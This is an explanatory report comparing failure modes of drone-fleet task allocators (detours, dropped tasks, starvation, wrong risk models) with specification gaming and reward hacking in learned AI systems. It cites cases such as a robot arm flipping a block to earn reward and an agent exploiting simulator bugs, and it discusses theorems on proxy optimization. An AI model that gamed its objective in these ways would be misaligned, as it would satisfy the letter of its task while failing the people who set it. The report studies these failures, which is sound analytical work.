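# Allocation failures in multi-vehicle planners compared with specification gaming in learned AI systems

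## What a multi-vehicle allocator does and what specification gaming means

A multi-vehicle allocator is a program that decides which vehicle in a fleet does which task, and in what order. Researchers have built allocators for drones that deliver medicine after a disaster, monitor a stretch of land or attack air defences. An engineer writes a formula, called the objective, that scores every possible plan. A search procedure, called the solver, then looks for the plan with the best score. Classical allocators do not learn, and anyone with access to the code can read both the formula and the search rules.

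An allocator sometimes returns a plan that has the best possible score but that the commander would reject on sight. The whole fleet may stay at base, or a task may wait indefinitely because something else always scores higher, a failure engineers call starvation. AI safety researchers use the term "specification gaming" for a similar pattern in systems that learn by trial and error, where an agent earns a high score in a way its designers never wanted. How much the two patterns have in common depends on what causes the allocator's bad plans, so this report first explains how planning works.

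### From a list of tasks to a plan

Alighanbari (2004), for example, looked for a way to assign targets to unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) fast enough to replan during a mission, in *Task Assignment Algorithms for Teams of UAVs in Dynamic Environments*, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The inputs are tables. One lists the coordinates of the waypoints, the places where vehicles perform tasks. Others list each vehicle's starting position, speed and munitions. A table of ones and zeros records which vehicle can do which task, so that a reconnaissance drone is never assigned a strike. Current allocators use similar data. *CC-OPI* (2026), a method for drone swarms in search and rescue, describes each drone by the supplies it carries, its speed, capacity and position, and each task by the supplies it needs, its location, service time and deadline.

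Every admissible plan must meet certain conditions, called constraints, whatever its score. No vehicle may cross a no-fly zone or use more munitions than it carries, and a drone that assesses the damage at a target must arrive after the drone that strikes it. The allocator also needs a planning model, a built-in description of the world that it uses to predict each plan's outcome. In Alighanbari's basic model, vehicles fly in straight lines around obstacles at top speed, so travel time is distance divided by speed.

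For each vehicle, the solver then lists the sets of waypoints it could serve. For each set, it tries every order of visits, keeps the shortest route and estimates the finishing time. It discards routes that take far too long. A standard optimization package then picks at most one of the remaining routes per vehicle, so that every waypoint is visited exactly once and the total score is as good as possible.

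The allocator revises that plan when the situation changes. In one of Alighanbari's simulations, two stealth aircraft (vehicles 1 and 2) remove missile sites, while three slower aircraft (3, 4 and 5), which cannot enter the range of a live site, handle the other targets. When vehicle 1 removes the first site, a shorter route opens for vehicle 4. The allocator recomputes the whole assignment, moves target T2 from vehicle 4 to vehicle 5 and gives vehicle 4 target T4 instead. Then a new missile site appears, and the two stealth aircraft get new tasks. Near the end, vehicle 5 discovers a seventh target and takes it on, while T2 and T4 go to vehicle 4, which had T2 at the start. These swaps followed changes on the battlefield, though someone who saw only the assignment log might mistake them for indecision.

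### Two objectives

The first of Alighanbari's objectives rewards speed. The solver looks for the plan that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$J_{\text{time}} = \bar t + \frac{\alpha}{N_v}\sum_{v=1}^{N_v} t_v, \qquad \bar t = \max_v t_v$$

Here $t_v$ is the time when vehicle $v$ finishes its mission, $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, and $\bar t$ is the largest $t_v$, the time when the last vehicle finishes. The second term is the average finishing time multiplied by $\alpha$, a weight below 1 that the designer picks.

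Alighanbari includes the second term because, without it, the best-scoring plan could contain needlessly long trajectories for every vehicle except the last to finish. Suppose one vehicle has a distant target and cannot finish before minute 12, while a second vehicle could finish at minute 5 or wander until minute 11. With $\alpha = 0$, both plans score 12, so the solver could return either. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the direct plan scores 12.85 and the detour scores 13.15, so the direct plan ranks better.

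*Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions* (2025) describes two widely used cost functions: MinMax, which minimizes the highest cost that any single robot incurs, and MinSum, which minimizes the total cost across all robots. Alighanbari's formula is a MinMax objective with a lightly weighted MinSum term.

The other objective drops the assumption that all targets matter equally. This time the solver makes the quantity as large as possible:

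$$J_{\text{value}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda^{t_i}\, s_i$$

There are $N$ waypoints. The task at waypoint $i$ has value $s_i$, a vehicle gets there at time $t_i$, and $\lambda$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes late visits worth less. A waypoint that no vehicle visits adds nothing to the sum. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a target worth 20 points counts for 15 after one unit of time, 11.25 after two and about 1.1 after ten. The discount has a military motive. Once an enemy learns that someone has located its mobile missile launcher, it starts to move the launcher, so a late visit to the old position achieves little.

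Alighanbari pairs the new formula with a relaxed constraint, so that vehicles no longer have to visit every waypoint. Vehicles sometimes cannot reach every target, and some targets are worth too little to justify the danger. A plan that skips a target, which the first formulation forbids, is therefore allowed under the second and may be what the designer intended.

Newer objectives tend to have more terms. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) combines seven, including mission completion time, energy use and workload imbalance, into one weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. Whoever chooses the weights is in effect deciding how much delay to accept for a given energy saving.

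### Four places where a plan can go wrong

A bad plan can come from the objective, the planning model, the input data or the solver. The symptoms overlap, so it is easy to blame the wrong part.

An error in the objective means that the designer wrote a formula that differs from what they wanted. Setting $\alpha$ to zero is a small example. Errors in constraints count too, because whether to write a requirement as a constraint or as part of the objective is a matter of convenience. In *Optimization Tradecraft*, which collects lessons from hundreds of planning projects for government and business, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) tell modellers to expect constraints to turn into objectives and vice versa. Alighanbari treats the munitions limit both ways, ruling out plans that leave too few munitions for the remaining targets in one version and only deducting points for them in another.

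The allocator scores plans using a model of the world, and that model can be wrong even when the objective captures exactly what the designer wants. For example, if the model treats the danger from a missile site as fixed, a plan in which one drone destroys the site before a second drone passes gets no credit for making the second drone's flight safer. The allocator then ranks the plans incorrectly.

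Input data are the numbers used in the formula on a given day. A target's value may come from a sensor reading, which fluctuates, or from an uncertain classification. Brown and Rosenthal warn that a solver gives no sign when its data are bogus or its model is missing a feature. They recommend crude checks, such as calculating how many cars could be built with all the steel the world produced this year. An answer of 2.1 or ten trillion would reveal an error in the figures or in the description of how car-making uses steel. Small errors matter too, because optimization has a reputation for turning small changes in inputs into what they call "breathtaking changes in advice".

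An exact solver returns a plan with a proof that no admissible plan scores better. A heuristic solver provides no such proof, but it is often the only kind fast enough for large fleets. Alighanbari gives an example in which a heuristic solver picks the worse plan, with one drone, two targets and $\lambda = 0.75$. A greedy solver, which always takes the best next step, sends the drone first to the target worth 20, because that visit earns 11.25 points, while going first to the nearer target, worth 14, would earn 10.5. The greedy plan earns 17.2 points in total, and the opposite order earns 21.5.

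In a second example, the greedy solver leaves the mission incomplete. Two drones carry two munitions each, type A on the first drone and type B on the second. Either type works on two of the four targets, but only A works on the other two. The greedy solver uses an A munition on a target that B could have served, which leaves only one A munition for the two A-only targets. An optimal plan serves all four targets by sending the first drone to the A-only targets and the second to the other two. The commander who receives the greedy plan sees that no drone visits one of the targets, but a faulty objective could have produced the same result.

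As a compromise, Alighanbari's own method plans a few waypoints ahead for each drone, fixes only the first and repeats. With eight drones and 40 waypoints, looking one waypoint ahead (the greedy case) took half a second and reached 92.5% of the best score found. Looking two ahead took 4.1 seconds and reached 98.9%. Looking three ahead took 66.4 seconds and gave the best score. A well-built heuristic can therefore produce plans that score close to the best found, at least on randomly generated problems like these. A grossly bad plan from such a solver is a reason to suspect a cause other than the heuristic.

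An engineer can often tell the four causes of a bad plan apart by substitution. If the problem is small enough, the engineer can run an exact solver on it, and if the bad plan disappears, the heuristic was at fault. If someone knows the true target values, the engineer can put them in and see whether the plan improves. The engineer can then run the plan in a more faithful simulator and compare its score with the one the allocator predicted. If the plan passes these tests and the commander still objects to it, the likely cause is the objective or its constraints.

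### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The standard definition of specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind. In the post's example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it.

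Taken literally, the definition is broad, but since Krakovna began collecting cases in 2018, she has reserved the term for behaviour that is clearly a hack and excluded solutions that are merely suboptimal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) similarly requires that an action be one that developers or users did not intend and that it score highly. The greedy solver's plan, with 17.2 points, is not specification gaming because it is poor by the formula's standard as well as the commander's. The needless detour under $\alpha = 0$ is a stronger candidate because its score ties with the best.

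Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward. For example, a simulated robot learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator's physics. They call this gaming because the designers had wrongly assumed that the physics was sound. By the same reasoning, allocation failures in a fleet can come from errors in the planning model as well as errors in the objective. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes, separating flawed rewards from bugs or missing limits in the environment. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

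"Reward hacking" is a more popular term than "specification gaming", but writers use it inconsistently. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers mean only exploiting a reward during training, whereas others mean exploiting any evaluation, including after training. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first introduces the two terms as synonyms and then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. There is also a formal definition, which compares the designer's true reward with the one in use. For a comparison with allocators, it helps to reserve "reward hacking" for specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal. A classical allocator has no training and no reward signal, so it may game a specification but cannot hack a reward in this sense.

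Goodhart's law underlies both terms. Dharna and colleagues give its common short form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later writers have divided the law into four categories, and allocation failures fit some of them better than others.

### Why the formula cannot show what its author wanted

People often first respond to a strange plan by saying, "The optimizer did what it was told." With an exact solver, this is true of every plan, good or bad, so it rules out a software fault but can't show whether the plan was a failure. That depends on what somebody wanted, which may differ from what the formula specifies.

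*TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a toy problem in which a manufacturer decides how many motors ($x$) to produce and how many machines ($y$) to assemble. The written problem is to maximize $2x + 5y$ subject to $2x + 3y \le 10$ and $x + y \le 4$, in whole numbers. The best answer is no motors and three machines, for a score of 15. But each machine needs a motor, and the modeller forgot to include that constraint. The user changes the plan to two motors and two machines, which meets the missing constraint but lowers the score to 14.

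The correction also doesn't reveal what was missing. The user's plan is the best one under the intended rule, $x \ge y$, but it is also the best under a flat cap of two machines, or under a different objective, $3x + 4y$, with no new constraint. These three repairs agree on this case but can give different plans when the capacities change. Identifying $x \ge y$ as the right repair requires knowing that machines contain motors, which the numbers don't show.

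The same problem occurs in drone fleets. *CC-OPI* counts a task as completed if a drone with the right supplies arrives by the deadline, even if the service finishes later. A plan that schedules arrivals for the last permitted minute meets this definition. Whether this is a failure depends on the reason for the deadline, which the formula does not take into account. A patient may need the medicine by noon, or noon may have been chosen because it is a round number.

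Evidence of intent must therefore come from other sources, which differ in strength. Researchers who build test environments can specify the intent themselves. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its simulated worlds a performance function, a second score hidden from the agent. It classes a problem as one of specification if this function differs from the reward, and as one of robustness if the two match. Fleet commanders have no such function, but they do have records of overrides, in which a user rejects a plan and substitutes another. Bouscary and colleagues use overrides as evidence, assuming that users depart from the proposed plan only when their own is strictly better.

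That is a strong assumption, because people also reject good plans that look odd. In the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator's error, but it helped AlphaGo win. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell the welcome solutions from the unwelcome ones.

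Statements of purpose written before the plan are better evidence, because nobody can have adjusted them to fit a reaction to it. Alighanbari explains that some low-value targets are not worth the risk, so skipping one is not a failure under the second objective. The same passage describes the loss of value as proportional to time, but $\lambda^{t}$ makes value fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The mismatch probably does little harm there, but a reader can notice it only because the sentence appears next to the formula. Brown and Rosenthal want such sentences for every model, in a summary without mathematics that anyone outside the field can read aloud and explain back. The summary has to answer five questions, including how the client will know that the analyst has succeeded.

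## Failures caused by what the objective leaves out

An allocator with a correct planning model, accurate data and an exact solver can still return a bad plan if its objective leaves out something the commander cares about. The harm depends largely on whether the missing thing competes with something the objective rewards. If saving one vehicle's fuel would not slow down any other vehicle, an objective that ignores fuel gives the solver no reason to save or waste it. But when a low-priority task needs the same vehicle as a high-priority task, the two compete, and the solver can choose the high-priority task every time.

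### Needless detours

Alighanbari's minimum-time objective gives a needless detour the same score as a direct route when $\alpha$, the weight on the average finishing time, is zero and the detouring vehicle isn't the last to finish. The solver has already found the shortest route through each set of targets, so any waste comes from dividing the targets badly. For example, two vehicles might swap targets, so that each flies to the farther one, and still finish before a third vehicle that has a long trip. When two divisions have the same score, the one the commander gets depends on details such as the order in which the solver examines the plans.

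Almost any positive weight is enough. Even $\alpha = 0.001$ would work, provided the solver doesn't stop early and accept a plan slightly worse than the best one.

The swap fits the letter of the definition of specification gaming, but the planner gains nothing from the waste, because the objective scores the wasteful plan the same as the efficient one. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block exploited its objective, since the flip earned the reward. A tiny weight is enough to break an exact tie, whereas a repair for exploitation has to outweigh whatever the bad behaviour gains.

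Some recent objectives still have this gap. *Cooperative Task Allocation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* (2025) scores plans on task reward, execution cost and execution time. Execution time is when the last task ends, and cost depends on each drone's value and the chance that its tasks fail, with no term for distance. A drone that isn't the last to finish could therefore visit its targets in a wasteful order without worsening any score, as long as it stayed within its range and met the timing rules. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead minimizes the fleet's total path length, so a detour by any drone worsens the plan's score.

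### Dropped tasks

Alighanbari's other objective, which adds up discounted task values, no longer requires the fleet to visit every target. In one simulation, three vehicles face five defended waypoints. The central one is worth 100 points, the others are worth 10 each, and each vehicle that returns to base adds another 50. When Alighanbari raises the danger to seven times its normal level, the best plan sends vehicles only to the central target and to the air defences that threaten the route to it. It skips the remaining 10-point waypoints. The planning model in this version accounts for how destroying one site makes later flights safer, so the omission comes from the point values.

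Suppose a vehicle earns 10 points for reaching a target and 50 for ending the mission safely at base, and that it survives each leg of the round trip with probability $r$. Staying at base earns 50 points and flying earns $10r + 50r^2$ on average, so the trip is worthwhile only if $r$ is above about 0.905. If ending safely at base earned 20 points instead, the threshold would fall to about 0.78. Whoever sets that value is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how dangerous a 10-point target may be before the fleet abandons it.

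Alighanbari intended some of this and wrote that certain targets are not worth the risk. But a commander who has promised each of five villages a visit cares about coverage, meaning that every village is visited. Coverage was a constraint under the earlier objective. Once the designer removes that constraint, a village affects the plan only through the points assigned to it.

In *A Task Allocation Cooperative Execution Method for Resource-Constrained UAVs in Complex Scenarios* (2026), drones monitor designated areas and intercept unauthorized objects. Each area gets at most one monitoring drone and may get none. The basic reward for an area is one divided by its average distance from the swarm, because an object close to the swarm leaves less time to respond. The score also deducts the distance the drone has to fly. A remote area therefore has both a smaller reward and a larger deduction,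 and if the deduction exceeds the reward, the best-scoring plan leaves the area unwatched. The paper justifies the distance rule as a way to keep travel short and responses quick. However, one of the paper's two stated goals is a high task completion rate, which counts remote and near areas equally.

### The task that is always next

Starvation is harder for a commander to spot than a dropped task, which can be found by reading the plan. In an invented example of starvation, one vehicle can serve one task per step, and all travel times are equal. The objective is the discounted value with $\lambda = 0.9$. A task worth 10 points is waiting, and a new task worth 20 arrives at every step. The allocator plans two steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

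Serving the 20-point task first earns $20 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.9^2 = 18 + 8.1 = 26.1$ points. The opposite order earns $9 + 16.2 = 25.2$. The vehicle therefore serves the 20-point task, and the plan schedules the 10-point task for the next step. By then another 20-point task has arrived, and the allocator puts the 10-point task second again. This repeats at every step, so the vehicle never serves the 10-point task. Because every plan includes that task, a commander who inspects only one plan will not see the failure.

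Adjusting the discount factor doesn't help. For two tasks worth $a$ and $b$ points, the advantage of serving $a$ first is

$$(a\lambda + b\lambda^2) - (b\lambda + a\lambda^2) = (a - b)\,\lambda(1 - \lambda)$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A task worth 19.9 points would starve just as one worth 10 would.

It is tempting to blame the short horizon, but an endless one gives the same behaviour. A vehicle that serves a 20-point task at every step forever earns

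$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 20 \times 0.9^{t} = 180$$

Serving the low task at step $t$ gains $10 \times 0.9^t$ but uses a step that would have earned $20 \times 0.9^t$, for a net loss of $10 \times 0.9^t$. The loss shrinks from 9 points at the first step to about 3.5 at the tenth, but it never becomes a gain, so the best endless plan never serves the low task. Because the vehicle would still skip the task even with perfect search over an unlimited horizon, the fault is in the objective. Correcting it would reduce the score fairly little, since serving the task immediately would lower the total by only 5%.

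In this example, the low task goes unserved only if the vehicle is fully occupied. If the 20-point tasks arrived every other step, the vehicle would serve the low task in between. An engineer who tests an allocator only under light demand could easily miss the problem.

### Ageing and its loophole

The usual patch is ageing, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. Operating systems use it when sharing a processor among programs. Suppose the low-value task gains 2 points for each step it waits, while new tasks still arrive worth 20. After five steps it ties with them at 20. After six it is worth 22, and an allocator that treats current values as fixed serves it first.

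An allocator whose planning model includes the growth in value behaves differently, because it can score more by delaying a task. Without the 20-point tasks, the vehicle is idle and the commander would want it to serve the low task at once. If the vehicle waits $k$ steps, the task is worth $10 + 2k$ points, which discounting multiplies by $0.9^k$. The discounted value is 10 with no wait, 10.8 after one step, 11.3 after two, 11.7 after three and 11.8 after four or five, and then it falls. The best-scoring plan therefore keeps the idle vehicle on the ground for four or five steps.

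Foresight also lengthens the wait when the vehicle is busy. Serving the low task after $k$ steps then earns $10 + 2k$ but displaces work worth 20, so the discounted gain is $(2k - 10) \times 0.9^k$. This gain is largest after a wait of 14 or 15 steps, compared with six for the allocator that ignored the growth.

Unlike the detour, this is exploitation, because the flaw makes the unwanted plan score strictly higher than the wanted one. The designer added points to express growing urgency, but the formula gives more points for a late service than for a prompt one.

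The allocator with the more accurate planning model also gives the worse service here. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a much more general result in the same direction. It gives conditions under which, for agents pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes, random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. A drone that idles for four steps does far less harm, but it too serves the commander worse because it optimizes better.

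If the formula deducts points while a task waits, instead of adding them to the eventual reward, an idle vehicle gains nothing by delaying. A flat deduction for each waiting task would not prevent starvation, though. In the busy example, one task is always waiting, whichever one the vehicle serves, so every plan loses the same amount. The deduction has to rise with the length of each wait. If it is 0.4 points for a task's first step of waiting, 0.8 for its second, 1.2 for its third and so on, the best endless plan serves the low task at the fourth step, and no task waits for more than one step after that.

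### Priorities in recent allocators

Recent papers still weight tasks by priority, but they differ in ways that affect starvation. In *A Task Allocation Cooperative Execution Method for Resource-Constrained UAVs in Complex Scenarios*, the reward for monitoring an area shrinks exponentially with delay and drops to zero once the deadline passes, which is the opposite of ageing. The paper's reason is that finding an object late delays the response to it, which makes sense for an intruder that may soon be gone. But the score still deducts flying distance, so visiting an overdue area has a negative value. Unless someone resets the deadline, the best-scoring plan will never include that area again.

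*Cooperative Task Allocation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* also gives each task a value, but requires the fleet to carry out every task exactly once. For a fixed list of known targets, this prevents both dropped tasks and starvation. The paper also criticizes planners that merge several objectives into one weighted sum, arguing that the weights make the result subjective. Its solver instead looks for a range of plans in which no plan beats another on one objective without doing worse on a different one. Some subjective judgement remains, because the reward objective still adds up task values, and somebody has to decide how much a reconnaissance flight is worth compared with a delivery.

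Liu and colleagues do not assign values to tasks. Their drones have to visit every target exactly once, over the shortest total distance. This requirement does not rule out starvation, because it sets no deadline for a visit. Their method also handles targets that appear during the mission. If new targets kept appearing close to the drones, an allocator could postpone a remote target indefinitely without breaking the rule, since the drones could still visit it later. The remote target would then starve because of its distance, just as the 20-point tasks caused starvation in the example.

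These papers show that explicit priorities are still in use, and that the constraints around an objective can matter as much as whether it contains priorities. There are too few papers here to show what most engineers do.

### When missing attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit some of what a human cares about. In their model, the human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, such as delivery speed or remaining fuel, and the human's utility $U$ rises with each one. The machine maximizes a proxy that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the others.

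The attributes also share a limited resource. A state of the world $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that increases with every attribute, so improving one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

Their first theorem is that if a machine keeps improving the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this freed to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

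Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. The floor may be perfectly tolerable, or the human may care little about the attribute. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the human is sure to end up badly off. Pick any level of utility $u$, however low. If the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the human's utility to $u$ or below. The guarantee holds for every incomplete proxy of this kind if and only if the set

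$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every $u$. In this setting, compact means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet the condition is for each attribute to matter less and less, relative to what it costs, as it grows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. The human values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. In the paper's simulation, the human's utility rises at first, so an early test would have made the proxy look good. Utility then levels off and falls as the system diverts more and more resources from diversity and well-being.

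The theorem helps distinguish the detour example from the starvation example. In the detour example, the two vehicles that swap targets could save fuel without slowing the third, and wasting fuel would not speed it up. Saving fuel therefore shares no resource with the rewarded attribute, so the theorem does not apply and the tie remains. In the starvation example, the objective omits keeping the longest wait short. This does share a resource with the rewarded attribute, because each step the vehicle withholds from the old task goes to a 20-point task. The wait grows without limit, as the first theorem suggests.

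The theorems only partly fit the vehicle planner. The proof assumes that attributes can be traded in arbitrarily small amounts, but a vehicle serves whole tasks. A vehicle with a free step serves the low task because skipping it would not help any other task. The second theorem also applies only if the harm from waiting can become severe enough. If the low task is a delivery that stops mattering after a week, the commander loses only the value of that delivery.

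A more serious mismatch is that the objective does include the 10-point task. Weighting an attribute wrongly is a different error from omitting it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth also studies when maximizing a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticizes the 2021 model for considering too few types of proxy. A proxy may respond to everything the human cares about and still be too simple.

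Cross and colleagues extend the analysis to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They show that when the attributes are bounded, if an efficient state (one in which no attribute can rise unless another falls) is bad for the human, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to that state. In their restaurant example, one such proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet is highest where the AI agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The result shows that such proxies exist but does not establish how likely a designer is to choose one.

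A small change to the fleet example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a vehicle has ten steps and plenty of tasks of both kinds, with no discount. The written objective gives 20 points for each high task and 10 for each low one, so the best plan spends all ten steps on high tasks. But the commander sees diminishing returns, and values $h$ high tasks and $l$ low tasks at $20\sqrt{h} + 10\sqrt{l}$. The best split for the commander is eight high tasks and two low ones, worth 70.7. The allocator's plan is worth 63.2 on the same scale, about 11% less. The written objective includes both kinds of task and ranks them in the right order, but its fixed weights don't reflect that the tenth high task matters less than the first.

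Marklund and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scenario Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is easy to avoid. They note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. Starvation in a fleet seems fixable too, since either a deduction that rises with waiting time or a hard limit on the wait would fix the example above. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which can be hard in the two-step version because every plan looks complete.

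### Is starvation just triage?

An engineer might reply that none of this is a failure, since a doctor doing triage properly treats the worst injuries first when there isn't enough help for everyone. This objection is strong in the busy example, where some task must always wait. Serving the 10-point task leaves a 20-point task waiting, which is the worse choice at every step if the points are right.

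The answer depends on what the points were meant to express. Someone who gives one task 20 points and another 10 wants the first done sooner, but would not necessarily let the second wait forever. Hospital staff are supposed to check on waiting patients because a delay can make a minor injury serious. In the example, the lower-value task is still worth 10 points after a hundred steps. If the discount ran from the task's arrival instead of from the latest replanning, the task would lose value as it waited, falling to about 3.5 points after ten steps.

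The triage defence also gets weaker as the gap in value narrows. If the waiting task is worth 1 point, serving it immediately loses 17.1 of the 180 points available, and a commander could reasonably refuse. If it is worth 19.9, serving it immediately loses only 0.09 points, yet a planner following the objective postpones it just as persistently. It's hard to believe that anyone who assigned those values wanted the task postponed in the second case.

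An engineer can tell the commander how long the task will wait under the current objective and how many points the plan would lose by serving it now, then ask which the commander prefers. If the commander leaves the task waiting, that is a triage decision and the allocator is working correctly. If the commander wants the task served anyway, the objective failed to account for a delay that mattered.

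## Failures caused by a wrong model of the world

Alighanbari used a simulated air raid to measure how much a wrong planning model can hurt performance. Three planners had the same drones, targets and point values but different models of the danger.

### Three models of the same danger

In this raid, three drones face five defended waypoints. The central waypoint is worth 100 points, each of the others is worth 10, and each drone's safe return is worth 50. Some air defences cover the way to the centre. The chance of losing a drone is proportional to the length of its path inside a defence's range. At the normal threat level, a drone that flies to the middle of one of the smaller defences survives with probability 0.96. Alighanbari also tries three and seven times that threat level, which lowers the probability to 0.88 and 0.72.

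The first planner ignores risk and plans as if every drone will survive. The drone bound for the central target takes off immediately, and another drone flies through the range of a large air defence without destroying it.

The second planner accounts for risk but treats it as fixed. For every possible route, it calculates the chance that the drone survives as far as each waypoint and multiplies the waypoint's points by that chance. In this model, destroying an air defence doesn't reduce the danger to the next drone that passes.

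In the third planner's model, the danger falls once a drone has struck a defence. The probability $q_{dv}$ that drone $v$ survives to its $d$th stop is

$$q_{dv} = q_{(d-1)v}\prod_{w} q_{dvw}$$

where the product runs over all the defences $w$. If the plan has some drone visiting defence $w$ before drone $v$ sets off for stop $d$, then $q_{dvw} = 1$. Otherwise $q_{dvw}$ is the usual chance of surviving that defence. The planner multiplies the points at each stop by $q_{dv}$, adds them up and makes a deduction for time.

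The plans had these expected values, in points:

| Planner | Normal threat | 3 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 251.3 | 173.1 | 81.4 |
| Fixed risk | 263.7 | 219.6 | 150.0 |
| Falling risk | 273.15 | 239.9 | 208.7 |

And these were the probabilities of reaching the central target:

| Planner | Normal threat | 3 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
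| Fixed risk | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Falling risk | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

At the normal threat level, the risk-ignoring and falling-risk planners give each drone the same waypoints, and their plans differ mainly in timing. The falling-risk planner holds the central drone at base until time 76, by which point the two larger defences are gone. The wait lengthens the mission from 219.5 to 276.5 time units but raises the chance of reaching the central target from 0.86 to 0.97.

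At seven times the normal threat, the risk-ignoring plan is worth 81.4 points. Leaving all three drones on the ground, as the fixed-risk planner recommends, is worth 150.

### Why the fleet stays at base

The fixed-risk planner becomes more cautious as the threat increases. At three times the normal threat, it keeps one drone at base and visits only three of the five waypoints. At seven times, it keeps all three there. This earns 150 points, 50 for each drone's safe return, and no mission scores higher in the planner's model.

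Under the risk-ignoring plan, the central drone reaches its target with probability 0.25 at this threat level. The raid is therefore worth at most 37.5 points on average, with 25 for the target and up to 12.5 for a safe return. Staying at base is worth a certain 50, so a lone drone should stay. The raid is worthwhile only if another drone clears the route first, and the fixed-risk model assigns no value to clearing it.

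An invented example with two drones isolates the effect. One air defence covers the route to a target worth 100 points. The first drone, the striker, survives each crossing of the defence's range with probability 0.4. The second drone, the escort, can attack the defence itself for 10 points and survives each leg with probability 0.8. A safe return is worth 50 points, as before. With fixed risk, the two missions are worth

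$$\text{striker: } 100 \times 0.4 + 50 \times 0.4^2 = 48, \qquad \text{escort: } 10 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.8^2 = 40$$

Both are below 50, so both drones stay and the plan scores 100.

If the danger vanishes once the escort has struck, the escort's return leg is safe and its mission is worth $10 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.8 = 48$ points. The striker waits, flies unopposed and earns 150, which brings the total to 198. The escort gives up 2 points compared with staying at base, and the striker gains 100.

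A commander who finds the whole fleet on the ground would probably blame the objective and ask for a lower reward for safe returns, but that change doesn't correct the model of risk. In the example, cutting the reward from 50 to 20 gets both drones flying, because the striker's mission is then worth 43.2 and the escort's 20.8. The fixed-risk model still includes no benefit from waiting, so they leave together, and the striker reaches its target with probability 0.4. Alighanbari's fixed-risk planner makes this mistake even at the normal threat level. It sends drones 1 and 2 off at the same time, although drone 1 would be safer if it waited for drone 2 to destroy a defence on its path.

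The error is also hard to detect by running the chosen plan in a better simulator, because the allocator correctly predicts that a fleet at base earns 150 points. To find the error, the engineer has to simulate a plan that the allocator rejected, such as one where the escort goes first.

### How far to trust these numbers

These are small simulations on a single map. Alighanbari calls the threat levels arbitrary and uses them only to show how performance changes as the danger grows.

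The falling-risk planner also had an advantage in the comparison, because Alighanbari scored all the plans with the falling-risk model. That planner maximizes almost exactly the quantity in the table, so it was almost certain to rank first, and the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking. Treating the risk as fixed lowers the score by about 9 points at the normal threat level, 20 at three times that level and 59 at seven times.

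Even the falling-risk model treats a defence as harmless once a drone is due to have visited it, whether or not that drone survived the trip. In the two-drone example, the escort fails one time in five, and a striker that sets off regardless then faces a live defence. This reduces the value of the striker's mission from 150 points to $0.8 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 48 = 129.6$, and that of the whole plan from 198 to 177.6. Sending the escort first is still much better than staying at base, but the 208.7 points and the 0.74 probability in the tables are probably too high.

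In a separate simulator that Boeing built for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Alighanbari ran a risk-ignoring planner with six drones, about 25 targets and ten missile sites, two of which were unknown at the start. The drones hit most of the medium-range sites, but several were shot down because longer-range sites protected those targets. A better plan would have attacked the long-range sites first. The run supports the view that ignoring risk caused the losses, but it doesn't test the falling-risk planner, which Alighanbari designed in response.

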